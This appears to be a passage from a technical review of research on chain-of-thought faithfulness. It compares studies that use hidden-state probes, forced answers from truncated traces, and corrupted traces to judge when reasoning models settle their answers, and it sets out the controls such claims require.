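| Task-trained 7B model | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.97 |
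| Qwen3-32B | – | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.94 |

With one digit left, the probe still does no better than chance. In a second task, determining whether a path connects two points in a graph, the probe likewise can't decode the answer until the trace reaches the end of the path.

The parity task shows convincingly that the model does not look ahead, since all the digits are in the prompt from the start. But partial progress on parity barely helps predict the answer. In the two sequences that Xu and colleagues print, the target digit makes up 18 of 41 digits and 9 of 14. When about half the digits are targets, even a perfect count of all but the last digit predicts the result little better than chance. Partial progress is more informative on most problems. Halfway through a science question, a model may have excluded two of the four options, and a probe could register that as partial evidence for the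 others.

Xu and colleagues also find early signals on the tasks that rely on knowledge. The probe's accuracy jumps at the first few tokens in CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions, and in MMLU. They call this signal a "gist" and argue that it doesn't come from a finished plan, because the probe's early accuracy was below the model's accuracy when it answered directly without reasoning. This comparison doesn't quite establish their point, because a direct answer uses the full computation of every layer, whereas the probe gets one hidden state from one layer. The probe could therefore be less accurate even if the model had settled the answer.

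Xu and colleagues then used the signal to decide when to skip reasoning. They let the model write five tokens, measured how concentrated the probe's probabilities were, and switched to a direct answer if they passed a strict threshold. With Qwen3-32B, the rule skipped more reasoning on the tasks where reasoning helped least:

| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Questions on which the rule skipped reasoning |
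| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CommonsenseQA | 77.6% | 82.3% | 16.2% |
| MMLU | 78.8% | 91.4% | 12.4% |
| GPQA | 42.6% | 63.8% | 1.2% |
| Parity | 46.8% | 80.9% | 0% |

Average accuracy over the 12 tasks fell by only 0.03 points, but the rule skipped reasoning on only 2.8% of all questions. Reasoning raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy on MMLU by more than 12 points. The trace therefore matters for many questions even on a test of recall, so the label "performative" is too broad.

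### Why some studies find the answer early and others late

Most of the disagreement comes from comparing different tasks. Boppana et al. and Xu et al. both find early signals on MMLU and weaker ones on GPQA. *Reasoning Theater* includes no task like Parity, and MMLU resembles neither Parity nor the graph task. Whether the model could give an answer without reasoning seems to best predict when that answer becomes decodable. Qwen3-32B guesses on Parity when it has to answer directly, and the probe cannot decode the answer until the model has finished counting. Eternis-Forecaster loses only 1.9 points without reasoning, and its answer is mostly in place at the end of the prompt. The ProsQA result from Li et al. is the exception, and it relies on the least direct measure of the model's answer.

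The probes also differ in a way that would make Xu and colleagues find answers later. An attention probe can use an earlier token where the answer was plainly visible, while a probe on a single hidden state can use only what the model carries at the current token. Boppana and colleagues found a gap of 56 points between attention and linear probes on the same model and questions. Xu and colleagues used a non-linear probe that is evidently stronger than the linear one, but they report that its confident positions are sparse along the trace. Between those positions, the answer might still be available to the model through attention to earlier tokens.

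Pooling can't recover an early answer on Parity. It only helps if some token contains the answer, and a model that guesses when forced to answer at the start shows no sign of having one. An attention probe might find the answer earlier on the mathematics and logic tasks, where Xu and colleagues also place the confident readings near the end.

Averaging over many traces can make sudden jumps in a probe's confidence look gradual. Xu and colleagues show individual traces, in which the probe goes abruptly from uncertain to nearly certain at a particular step. Boppana and colleagues plot the average over many questions. If each GPQA-Diamond trace had one sudden jump and the jumps came at different points, the average would still rise smoothly. The gradual curve for GPQA-Diamond therefore doesn't show that confidence builds gradually in any single trace.

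The late jump on Parity might also occur because the probe is responding to an answer that the model is about to write, instead of to its final answer. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) tries to separate these two signals. The distinction matters little for Parity, because the count is finished by the time of the jump. It matters more for traces that mention several candidate answers.

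Training both kinds of probe on the same traces, from both Parity and MMLU, would show how much of the remaining difference comes from the method. Probes need access to hidden states, so all of these studies use open models. The largest, R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, date from 2025. If stronger models can answer more questions without reasoning, their answers should be decodable early on harder tests than MMLU, but the size comparison within one family of models only weakly supports this prediction.

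## What an answer probe may be reading instead

When a model weighs several options in its trace, it writes their names. Just before it writes "B", its hidden state must contain the information needed to produce "B", whether it goes on to choose B or reject it. Near the end of a trace, the option the model is about to name is often its final answer, so a probe trained to predict final answers can score well there by detecting the next word rather than a decision.

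The signal can start several tokens before the name. *Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a single hidden state of GPT-J-6B, an older open model, predicts tokens two or more positions ahead. At some layers, the predictions matched the model's own more than 48% of the time. Excluding only the token before each mention would therefore not remove the problem.

### Two probes at the same token

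In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon look at places where the model is about to name a candidate that is not its final answer. They train two probes that have the same design and use the same hidden states, one to predict the next candidate mentioned and the other to predict the final answer. The comparison shows whether the next candidate or the final answer is easier to decode at that point.

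Han and colleagues' main task is DecisionDepth, a set of synthetic logic puzzles in which every candidate appears once and in the same role, so surface features don't reveal the answer. They tested Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. Qwen's reasoning mode was off, and the prompt asked both models to write out a solution before answering, so the texts are ordinary step-by-step solutions rather than a reasoning model's traces. They kept only correct solutions in which the model named a wrong candidate before the right one, and took the token just before the first wrong candidate. This left 353 solutions for Qwen, about a third of its correct ones.

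The probe gives candidate k the score

sₖ = (Ux) · (Vaₖ),

where x is the last layer's hidden state, aₖ is a vector for the candidate taken from the same layer, and U and V are learned matrices that each reduce their input to four numbers. For Qwen it has only 20,480 weights, which leaves it little room to solve the puzzle itself.

The two probes need different baselines. With K candidates, a guess at the final answer is right 1/K of the time. The next mention is always a wrong candidate here, so a probe that had learned only to avoid the right one would already succeed 1/(K − 1) of the time. With five candidates, the baselines are 20% and 25%. Han and colleagues subtract the average baseline from each accuracy and define

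gap = [accuracy on next mention − mean of 1/(K − 1)] − [accuracy on final answer − mean of 1/K].

For Qwen on DecisionDepth, in percentage points, this gives

(96.6 − 23.4) − (22.1 − 18.6) = 73.2 − 3.5 = 69.7.

The published gap is 69.6. The discrepancy could come from rounding or from how the training runs were combined. Each figure is a median over three runs, and the difference between two medians need not equal the median of the differences. The second explanation must apply to the third row below, where the same subtraction gives 50.1 but the published gap is 51.1.

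| Model and task | Solutions | Next mention (baseline) | Final answer (baseline) | Published gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-4B, DecisionDepth | 353 | 96.6% (23.4%) | 22.1% (18.6%) | 69.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, DecisionDepth | 308 | 86.7% (24.4%) | 24.0% (19.2%) | 57.5 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, BBH logical deduction | 379 | 70.5% (21.1%) | 16.6% (17.3%) | 51.1 |

BBH logical deduction is a public set of ordering puzzles. Only 61 solutions to these puzzles met the strict condition, so the last row includes positions after the model had named the right answer.

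The next-mention result is well supported. When Han and colleagues shuffled the labels, or used a random token elsewhere in the same solution, accuracy fell to around the baseline or below. Their conclusion that the final answer can't be decoded is less certain. They required an accuracy at least three standard errors above the baseline, which with 353 solutions means about six points. When they used the first wrong mention in each solution regardless of what came before it, they had 883 solutions, and an excess of 4.5 points passed the test, though it would have failed with 353. Llama's 4.8-point excess is about 2.1 standard errors, which would pass a conventional 5% test. Both models probably contain a faint final-answer signal, but it is far weaker than the next-mention signal.

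### Timing and layers

Han and colleagues also followed the final-answer probe through Qwen's solutions, counting tokens from the point where the conclusion first names the answer:

| Position | Accuracy on final answer |
| --- | --- |
| 16 tokens before | 18.2% |
| 4 tokens before | 39.3% |
| 1 token before | 85.7% |
| 2 tokens after | 38.9% |

Once a model has written its answer, it can retrieve it through attention, so the hidden states that follow don't need to contain it. This would explain why probe accuracy falls after the answer is written. The late rise in accuracy could mean that the model works out the answer only at the end, as Xu and colleagues found for Parity, but that wouldn't explain the fall. A probe on a single token therefore measures what information the model needs at that token, which is a poor guide to whether it has already worked out the answer.

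The last layer feeds directly into the choice of the next token, so it almost certainly carries a strong signal for the next mention. To check whether this explained the gap, the researchers repeated the test at four earlier layers of Qwen's 32. At layer 16, the probes could decode neither target. At layer 20, they already scored 90.6% on the next mention and 21.2% on the final answer, and the gap stayed as wide at layers 24 and 28. Choosing a layer somewhat before the last is a common precaution, but on this task it doesn't keep a probe from reading the next mention instead of the final answer.

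### Could the probe have missed the final answer?

A low score might only mean that the probe is too weak. Han and colleagues tested this by planting a signal, which means adding the right candidate's vector aₖ to each hidden state and training the final-answer probe again:

| Strength of planted signal | Qwen, DecisionDepth | Llama, DecisionDepth | Qwen, BBH |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full | 97.5% | 86.7% | 87.9% |
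| 0.1 | 31.7% | 28.9% | 17.7% |
| 0.03 | 24.9% | 21.7% | – |
| None | 22.1% | 24.0% | 16.6% |
| Baseline | 18.6% | 19.2% | 17.3% |

On DecisionDepth, the probe can detect a planted signal at a tenth of full strength, so it can detect an answer in at least one form. But this is the easiest possible signal for it to find, because the probe compares the hidden state with the vectors aₖ, and the planted signal is one of those vectors. If a model represents its answer in another form, the probe could miss it even at a much higher strength. The test is also noisy, since Llama's accuracy was lower with the faintest planted signal than with none.

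In a second test, the researchers checked whether a larger probe could find the answer before the solution begins. They trained four probes on Qwen's hidden states for the puzzle text, the largest with 6.3 million weights. From the smallest probe to the largest, accuracy on the training puzzles rose from 30.0% to 95.9%, while accuracy on new puzzles stayed between 15.7% and 19.3%, against a baseline of 17.6%. The larger probes were memorising the training puzzles, so it's unlikely that the small probe was too small to find an early answer in the puzzle text. But the researchers didn't try the larger probes just before a mention, where the main result comes from.

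Llama may not have had an early answer for the probes to find. When it has to answer a DecisionDepth puzzle immediately, it is right 17.8% of the time, which is about chance (17.9%). DecisionDepth resembles Parity in this respect, so neither task can show whether probes mistake the next mention for a decision when a model can answer the question immediately.

The BBH puzzles come closer to such a test. In a pilot, Qwen solved 58% of them without writing a solution, compared with 17% expected by chance, so it can produce the answer to many of these puzzles very early. The final-answer probe still scored no better than chance. But on this task it also failed to detect the planted signal at a tenth of full strength, so its score may reflect the probe's limits as much as the model.

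### The opposite result on MMLU

Han and colleagues then found a case where the final answer is much easier to decode than the next mention. They ran Qwen3-8B on MMLU questions with its reasoning mode on. This time they used an attention probe that pools the whole trace so far, like the one Boppana and colleagues used. The final answer was whatever the model chose, right or wrong, and the next mention was the first option letter in the following 64 tokens. They tested every position in the trace where the two differed.

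The baseline for each probe always named the most common letter. At layer 22, the next-mention probe beat its baseline by 23.0 points and the final-answer probe beat its baseline by 62.8, a difference of −39.8 points (97.5% interval −45.9 to −33.6, 467 questions). At layer 31, the difference was −40.3 points.

At every position in this test, the next letter is the wrong answer to the question "what will the model choose?". A probe that detected only the next mention would have failed each time, so the final-answer probe must have used something else. Several further checks, which the researchers added after seeing the result, narrow down what that was:

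- Before the trace had mentioned any option letter, the final-answer probe still beat its baseline by 40.2 points.
- On the 102 questions that the model got wrong, the probe named the model's answer 79.8% of the time and the correct one 11.5% of the time. It was evidently not solving the questions itself.
- Copying the most recently mentioned letter beat the baseline by only 17.5 points.
- In the 242 questions with positions on both sides of the final letter's first mention, accuracy was 73.1% before that mention and 90.0% after it.

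The first of these checks matters most for early decodability, but it misses answers that a model gives without a letter, such as "Paris fits best." Han and colleagues had to abandon the test on Llama-3.1-8B because that model lists the options from A to D and then states its conclusion without the letter. Some of the 40.2 points could likewise come from answers that Qwen3-8B had already expressed in words. A text monitor would have shown how many, but Han and colleagues report only one text-based comparison, which copies the latest letter.

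The size of the difference is also hard to interpret, because the final answer stays the same throughout a trace while the next mention keeps changing. Always guessing the best single letter for each question would predict the next mention only 57.7% of the time. The result shows which target this probe predicts better, but it doesn't measure how much information the hidden states contain about each target.

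The MMLU result makes it less likely that the early readings from Boppana and colleagues' probe only reflected which option the model would mention next. In their "New World Order" example, a probe that followed the next mention would have kept switching between options, but theirs stayed with one. This is a single trace, though, and they didn't train a next-mention probe for comparison.

### A failed replication and an unfinished comparison

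Before turning to Qwen3-8B, Han and colleagues tried to reproduce the finding that a probe can decode the answer early, using R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, and failed. A quarter of the way through the trace, their probe predicted the final letter correctly 29.4% of the time, compared with 26.7% for always guessing the most common letter. Its accuracy reached 91.5% only at the end of the trace.

Boppana and colleagues' probe averaged 64.5% accuracy over whole traces of the same model. They describe its accuracy as flat until late in the trace, so it must have been well above 29% early on. The most likely reason for the difference is that Han and colleagues' probe could use only a 64-token window. If the answer can be read from only a few earlier tokens, a short window will usually miss them. Han and colleagues also had at most 670 traces, because 330 of their 1,000 samples didn't reach an answer within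 4,096 tokens. The missing traces are unlikely to explain the failure, because they presumably came from harder questions, and dropping those should have made early prediction easier.

On this model too, the probes tracked the option the model was about to mention. Just before the first mention of an option that the model would not choose, they scored 79.4% on that option and 30.3% on the final letter. But a probe trained on shuffled next-mention labels still scored 42.6%, compared with 33.3% for a uniform guess among three options. Models tend to discuss options in alphabetical order, so the next letter is partly predictable without the hidden states. Han and colleagues decided not to count this result as evidence. Using 42.6% as the baseline would still leave a gap of 33 points, but they chose that correction after seeing the data.

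DecisionDepth and MMLU gave opposite results, and the two experiments differed in model, task, type of probe, positions and reasoning mode. To find out which difference mattered, the researchers planned to test two models on both tasks with the same full-trace probe. Only half of the comparison produced results:

| | DecisionDepth | MMLU |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-4B | next-mention probes mostly failed to train | final answer ahead by 35.6 points |
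| Qwen3-8B | one next-mention probe per layer got worse during training | final answer ahead by 39.8 points |

The 35.6-point figure for Qwen3.5-4B, from layer 19, is exploratory because the probes had failed a preliminary training check and the researchers went ahead under rules written afterwards. At layer 27, the next mention was ahead by 34.5 points in one of the three training runs, but the final answer was ahead by more than 30 in the other two, so the average there means little.

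Even so, the table shows that a difference between models isn't needed to explain the reversal, because results for Qwen3.5-4B favoured the next mention in the original DecisionDepth experiment and the final answer on MMLU. The task is a strong candidate explanation, because on MMLU the model often has an answer before it starts reasoning, while on DecisionDepth it has to work one out. The type of probe could also explain the reversal. Running the full-trace probe on DecisionDepth would have separated these explanations, but that half of the experiment failed.

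### A failed probe does not show that information is absent

The hidden states must contain the next mention despite the DecisionDepth failures. A model about to write a name needs that information, and the simpler probe had found it in Qwen3.5-4B with 96.6% accuracy. The fault was therefore in the larger probe, its training or its labels. If the final-answer probe had failed in the same way, the failure could easily have been reported as evidence that the model had not yet decided.

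A probe can also fail because it is built to read the right information in the wrong form. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small network on lists of moves in the board game Othello and tested whether its hidden states contained the board position. Linear probes for whether each square was black, white or empty were wrong at least 20% of the time, only slightly better than on an untrained network. A non-linear probe reduced the error to 1.7%, and the researchers concluded that the network did not store the board in a simple linear form.

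*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) changed only the labels, from the colour of each Othello disc to whether it belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, and linear probes reached 99.6% accuracy. The network stores discs by owner. Black is the mover's colour on one turn and the opponent's on the next, so no fixed weighted sum can recover the colour on every turn. An answer probe trained to predict a letter could fail in the same way if the model represents its preferred option by content or by its place in the list.

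Han and colleagues ran into a version of this problem when they looked for the answer at the end of MMLU prompts. Their first probe represented each option by its text and couldn't reliably detect even a planted answer, because a question's options are often close in meaning. A second probe, which used a fixed code for each of the four positions in the list, recovered 88.2% of answers planted at a tenth of full strength. On the unaltered hidden states it scored 26.6%, where chance is 25%. This rules out a signal resembling the planted code at the token they tested, but not other signals that an attention probe might collect from the rest of the prompt.

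### When the probe learns the task itself

The opposite mistake is to credit the model with something that the probe has learned on its own. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that predict a word's part of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model. For comparison, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and used that label wherever the word occurred. These labels have no linguistic meaning, so a probe can get them right only by recognising each word and memorising its label. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity:

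| Probe | Part of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes perform equally well on the real task, but the non-linear one could have reached nearly the same accuracy on meaningless labels, so its high score is weaker evidence about ELMo. Reducing its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 and barely lowered its accuracy.

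These labels carry over to the test data because the same words appear in new sentences, unlike the random labels in Boppana and colleagues' control. In *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method, Belinkov (2021) points out that it is less clear how to build such a control for properties of whole sentences. Final answers present the same difficulty, because a test question normally has no counterpart in the training set whose label the probe could have memorised.

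Position in the text does recur across questions, and Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) controlled for it in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*. Their linear probes predict whether a hidden state from a step-by-step solution, when copied into a prompt that asks for an immediate answer, makes the model answer correctly. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. On Llama-3.1-8B, the real probes averaged an AUC of 0.836 over 25 tasks, compared with 0.615 for probes trained on one random label per position and 0.552 when the real labels were shuffled among states at the same position.

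Position therefore explains only a small part of the result. But the shuffling also breaks the link between a state and its question, so the control can't show whether the real probe partly detects easy questions. Question difficulty needs a separate control, as it does for probes that predict correctness.

### Controls for a claim of early commitment

Someone who claims that a model has settled its answer early should be able to show that the probe isn't using a simpler signal, and that the prediction stays the same afterwards. The studies so far suggest these controls:

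- A second probe for the next candidate mentioned, trained at the same positions, with the final-answer probe's accuracy given separately for positions where the two targets differ. Without this separation, a high average may come mostly from places where the model is about to write its answer.
- Baselines that include the model's habits. If it usually goes through the options from A to D, a uniform guess is too easy to beat, and the baseline should use the order of discussion.
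- A strong reader of the text alone. On Kirin's logic questions, a classifier that used only word frequencies had an AUC 0.118 below the hidden-state probe's, but the fine-tuned language model was a stronger reader. *Why2Speak* (2026), which examines models that must decide whether to intervene, found that probes beat a word-frequency classifier only modestly before the reasoning began, and by much more after it.
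- A choice of layer and settings that doesn't use the test questions. *Why2Speak* chose layers by cross-validation within the training data. All positions from one question should also stay on the same side of the split, because neighbouring hidden states are nearly copies of each other.
- For a claim that no answer is present yet, proof that the probe trained properly and can detect a planted signal, preferably one that doesn't match the probe's own design.
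- The share of individual traces in which the predicted answer stays the same from the claimed moment to the end. A probe can be right 80% of the time at every point while many traces switch answers along the way, and an answer that still switches is not a commitment.

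## Cutting off or corrupting the rest of the trace

A probe can find information about the answer in a hidden state, but it can't show that the model is already able to give that answer. Cutting off the trace and forcing an answer tests this directly. If the forced answer matches the one given after the full trace, the question and the text so far were enough for the model to reach it.

Later text can still affect the answer even when the earlier text is enough to produce it. A recheck that finds no error leaves the answer unchanged, but it might have changed the answer if there had been an error. Testing this requires altering the text and checking whether the answer changes. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) both cut traces off and corrupted them. They conclude that traces often pass a sharp boundary, after which the remaining text is "epiphenomenal",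 a by-product with little or no influence on the answer.

### Locating the largest jump

The experiments used three open reasoning models: gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4. The questions came from MATH-500, AIME 2025, GPQA-Diamond and ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles that take many deductions. Scalena and colleagues split each trace into sentences and forced an answer after every one by adding "Therefore, the final answer is" and an open answer box. A trace of n sentences gives n + 1 forced answers, including one from the question alone. A program compared each with the answer after the full trace, treating 1.5 and 3/2 as equal and ignoring whether the answer was correct.

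Each forced answer has a confidence pᵢ, the highest probability that the model gives to any first token of the answer. The threshold for a guess lies halfway between the confidence with no trace and the confidence with the full trace:

τ = p₀ + ½(pₙ − p₀).

If confidence is at or below τ, the model has no guess. If confidence is above τ, the model has a mid-guess when the forced answer differs from its final answer and a final guess when the two match. The commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest rise in confidence from the previous sentence, pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁.

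In an invented trace of five sentences, the model might briefly favour a wrong answer before it reaches its final one:

| Sentences kept | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confidence | .20 | .25 | .70 (wrong answer) | .40 | .88 | .90 |
| Rise | – | .05 | .45 | −.30 | .48 | .02 |
| Stage | no guess | no guess | mid-guess | no guess | final guess | final guess |

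The threshold is .20 + ½(.90 − .20) = .55, and the boundary is at sentence 4, where confidence rises by .48. The threshold only sorts sentences into stages and doesn't affect where the boundary falls.

If the wrong guess had a confidence of .75 instead of .70, the rise at sentence 2 would be .50. The formula as printed would then put the boundary at the wrong guess, two sentences before the model reaches its final answer. An appendix on a different problem avoids this by defining pᵢ as the probability of the first token of the final answer. With that definition, a confident wrong guess lowers pᵢ, and the boundary returns to sentence 4.

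But the appendix's definition can't produce the three stages. If the first token of the final answer has more than half the probability, the forced answer starts with that token, so it can differ from the final answer only if the two share a first token. The study discards traces in which that happens, which would leave almost no mid-guesses. Presumably the researchers used the highest probability of any answer for the stages and the probability of the final answer for the boundary, though they don't say so. Two results suggest that the boundary rarely falls at a wrong guess. They report that confidence stays above the threshold after the boundary in every trace, which rules out a drop to .40 like the one in the example. They also found that the AIME traces kept for a later test of gpt-oss-20b all gave the final answer when cut at the boundary.

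### Where the boundary falls

For gpt-oss-20b on MATH-500, the largest rise in confidence was a median of 4.6 times the second largest across 3,119 traces. Most confidence values were close to either the no-trace level or the full-trace level. Xu and colleagues' probes showed similarly abrupt changes within individual traces, so results from two different methods indicate that answers tend to appear suddenly.

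A sudden jump may only mean that the model has finished a calculation, such as the digit count in Parity. Its confidence in the first token would then stay low until the last operation and rise all at once. The boundary would mark the end of the necessary work, as the researchers argue, but it wouldn't show that the model had hidden a decision from the reader, because the sentence at the boundary might state the result. The researchers didn't use a text monitor to check whether it did.

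The boundary came after 13–23% of the tokens for Gemma 4, depending on the dataset, and after 43–68% for gpt-oss-20b. The researchers infer that its position depends mainly on the model family and less on the task's difficulty. But their sample is poorly suited to testing the effect of difficulty, because it leaves out questions the model answers correctly without a trace. Boppana and colleagues found the earliest commitment on such easy questions.

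Other studies define the moment of settling differently. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (Datta, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also forces an answer after every sentence, but uses the last time the answer switches. *Settle* (Brown, Fu and Russell, 2026) uses the first correct forced answer that all later ones repeat. *Concise-9B* (Lorup, 2026) forces an answer every 2,048 tokens and treats the answer as fixed once every later forced answer matches the final one. *TRACES* (Belkhiter, Tirupathi and colleagues, 2026) uses the first correct forced answer, even if the model later gives a different one.

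| Study | Model and questions | The answer counts as settled at | Share of the trace that follows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scalena and colleagues | Gemma 4, four datasets | the largest rise in confidence | 77–87% |
| Scalena and colleagues | gpt-oss-20b, four datasets | the largest rise in confidence | 32–57% |
| Datta and colleagues | gpt-oss-20b, mathematics | the last switch | 25% |
| Datta and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, mathematics | the last switch | 43% |
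| Brown and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 | the first lasting correct answer | 79% (median) |
| Lorup | Qwen3.5-9B, two mixed sets | the first lasting answer | 54% and 64% |
| Belkhiter and colleagues | three models, five datasets | the first correct answer | about 67% of steps |

Two studies of Qwen3-4B on similar mathematics problems report 43% and 79% of the trace left, partly because they include different traces. Brown and colleagues' median covers only the 88% of traces in which a correct answer settled early, including those that had it from the start. Datta and colleagues' average evidently leaves out traces whose answer never switches, because counting those as 100% would make several of their averages much higher.

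Both studies ran gpt-oss-20b at medium reasoning effort, and Datta and colleagues found its answers much less settled. On mathematics problems, its forced answer switched almost 14 times per trace on average. After many of these switches, the model returned to its earlier answer within a few sentences. When the researchers counted a new answer only if it lasted several sentences, they found fewer than three switches per trace, but the last one still came about 72% of the way through.

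Some of the switches may be artefacts. Datta and colleagues compared only the most probable token of each mathematical answer, so a change from 1.5 to 3/2 could count as a switch. Scalena and colleagues' checking program would treat the two as the same answer. Even if some switches are artefacts, a claim that half of a trace is idle means little without the rule used to measure it.

### What the sample and the prompt leave out

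Scalena and colleagues dropped every trace in which the model could answer correctly from the question alone, so easy questions can't inflate the share of text after the boundary. They also dropped traces that raised the probability of the correct answer by less than 0.5. That rule removes nearly every trace ending in a wrong answer, so the study provides little evidence about models that reach a right answer and then abandon it, or that never settle on any answer.

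Another rule removed traces in which a different forced answer began with the same token as the final one. If the final answer is 49 but the model currently favours 420, a high probability for "4" is little evidence that it favours 49. The rule removed about 9% of each model's traces overall, but 57% of Gemma 4's 90 traces on AIME, leaving only 39.

The rate was this high because Gemma often wrote a sum such as 21 + 56 − 7 = 70 inside the answer box, where the procedure allowed up to 64 tokens. The model could therefore finish its calculation after the trace had been cut. Its confidence in the first token could also jump once it had computed the 21, before it had computed the 70. Both effects would place the boundary too early.

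The forcing prompt itself pushes the model towards an answer. A model that would have kept weighing two options has to choose one, and the probability it gives that option may overstate how strongly it favoured it before the prompt. Scalena and colleagues acknowledge this and limit their conclusions to the answer the model would give if stopped.

Interruption can also make a model look less ready than it is. Lorup compared Qwen3.5-9B's answers from traces it had finished on its own with answers forced by cutting off another of its traces at the same length. Across three sets of finished traces, the model solved 9 to 32 more of 1,276 problems than it did when forced to answer. A forced answer can therefore either overstate or understate the model's readiness.

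Forced answers reveal more than a search of the text for conclusions. Lorup also looked for explicit statements such as "the answer is" and took the first one after which all such statements agreed. Only 5–11% of the tokens came after that point, whereas 41–64% came after the forced answer stopped changing. Some of the difference may come from answers a reader could already see, because the search would miss a result written as "so x = 70".

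### Changing numbers on either side of the boundary

To compare the two parts of the trace, Scalena and colleagues changed some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's AIME traces by between 1 and 5 and forced a new answer. In one condition, they kept the whole trace and changed only numbers after the boundary. In the other, they cut the trace at the boundary and changed numbers in what remained. These are the shares of runs in which the original answer survived:

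| Numbers changed | Changes after the boundary, full trace kept | Changes up to the boundary, later text removed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 95% | 61% |
| 50% | 72% | 27% |

Damaging the earlier text clearly does more harm. But the original answer survived in only 72% of runs when the later text was altered, which doesn't fit the claim that the later text has no influence. The text up to the boundary was intact in these runs and gave the original answer every time on its own, so the altered later text changed the answer in the other 28%.

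The model may have copied a changed number. AIME answers are whole numbers, and a model that has finished tends to restate its result. If 70 appears early in the trace and 72 near the end, a model asked for the final answer might repeat the later number. The change would then have influenced the answer without showing that the model follows the reasoning in its rechecks. An experiment could distinguish copying from following the reasoning by changing only the working and leaving every restatement of the answer alone.

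Copying may also explain much of the losses when numbers in the trace are changed. If the boundary sentence is the only place that states the answer, and the model copies it from there, changing 20% of the numbers would change the answer itself in about 20% of runs. That would account for roughly half of the observed losses. With 50% of the numbers changed, the same effect would account for about two thirds.

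The comparison is also uneven, because the model could still read an intact earlier part when the researchers damaged the later text, but when they damaged the earlier part, they removed the later text that might have helped. They did not test damaging the text before the boundary while leaving the text after it intact. If the later text contains an independent recheck, the model might recover the right answer from it.

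### When an idle check becomes useful

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, the source of the number-changing method, ran something close to the missing condition for individual steps. For each step s and final answer a, they measured two differences in probability:

necessity = P(a | earlier text intact, s intact) − P(a | earlier text intact, s altered)

sufficiency = P(a | earlier text altered, s intact) − P(a | earlier text altered, s altered).

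A recheck can score much higher on sufficiency than on necessity. Suppose that altering the recheck lowers the probability of the final answer from .95 to .94 when the earlier text is intact, but from .60 to .10 when the earlier text is damaged. Its necessity is .01 and its sufficiency is .50. Cutting the trace before this recheck would make it look useless, although the model relies on it when the earlier text is damaged.

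Zhao and colleagues average the absolute values of the two measures into one score. By this stricter standard, many steps still contribute almost nothing. On MATH, about 35% of steps from Kimi-K2.6, a model with roughly a trillion parameters, and nearly 60% of steps from Qwen3.6-35B scored no higher than 0.005. Some of these steps were rechecks. In one case, a correct recheck followed damaged working, but the model did not use it and gave the wrong answer. In another, the model used the recheck and recovered.

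Steps late in the trace scored higher on average, whereas they would be expected to score lower if later text generally had little effect on the answer. Copying may again explain this, because a late step is more likely to state the answer and, once the researchers have altered everything before it, may contain the only correct copy. The score shows that the model uses such a step, but not whether it uses the reasoning or just the number at the end.

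In *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), Ye, Wong and colleagues combined corruption with truncation. They altered one step, removed everything after it and measured the loss of confidence in the correct answer. In three older, non-reasoning models, they place the most influential step 70–85% of the way through the solution. The positions they list for individual models and tasks range from 63% to 100%, and in two cases the last step mattered most. They acknowledge that a small loss could mean that the model doesn't rely on the altered step or that the earlier steps were already sufficient. The design also can't show whether later text would have repaired the damage.

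### Letting the model continue after the damage

A forced answer gives the model no chance to correct an error. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) instead corrupted a trace and let the model continue writing. They tested nine open reasoning models on mathematics, science and logic problems that all nine could solve. At points between 10% and 90% of the way through each trace, they made one of seven changes, such as adding a faulty step, inserting a false mathematical fact or replacing a step with an unrelated Wikipedia paragraph. The model then wrote eight continuations, and the researchers counted a recovery if at least five reached the correct answer.

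Most models recovered from nearly all the damage to their traces. After a false fact, for example, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B wrote that this was "not quite right" and returned to the wording of the problem. Expressions of doubt rose immediately after the damage and returned to normal within about five sentences. Models can therefore catch errors as they continue writing, at least on problems they can solve. Early damage did more harm than late damage, and the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, did worst.

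These results look far better than those of Scalena and colleagues, who changed 20% of the earlier numbers and found that 61% of forced answers survived. The gap probably comes partly from letting the model keep writing and partly from the amount of damage. A single bad step leaves the earlier working intact, whereas changing a fifth of the numbers spreads errors throughout. None of these studies applied the same damage to the same traces and compared a forced answer with a free continuation, which would measure how much the model repairs in the later text.

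Swapping models partway through a trace gives more direct evidence that the continuation matters. Von Recum and colleagues damaged traces 30% of the way through and had either the same model or a different one finish them. The 1.5-billion-parameter model recovered on 65.3% of problems when it continued its own traces and on 67.1% when it continued those of the much stronger QwQ-32B. QwQ-32B recovered on 97.1% even when it continued the small model's traces. At 30%, the outcome depended mostly on which model wrote the rest and hardly at all on which wrote the beginning. For gpt-oss-20b, 30% is well before the boundary, so this doesn't contradict the claim about later text. It does mean that the forced answer from a prefix can be a poor guide to the answer a model will reach if it continues from that prefix.

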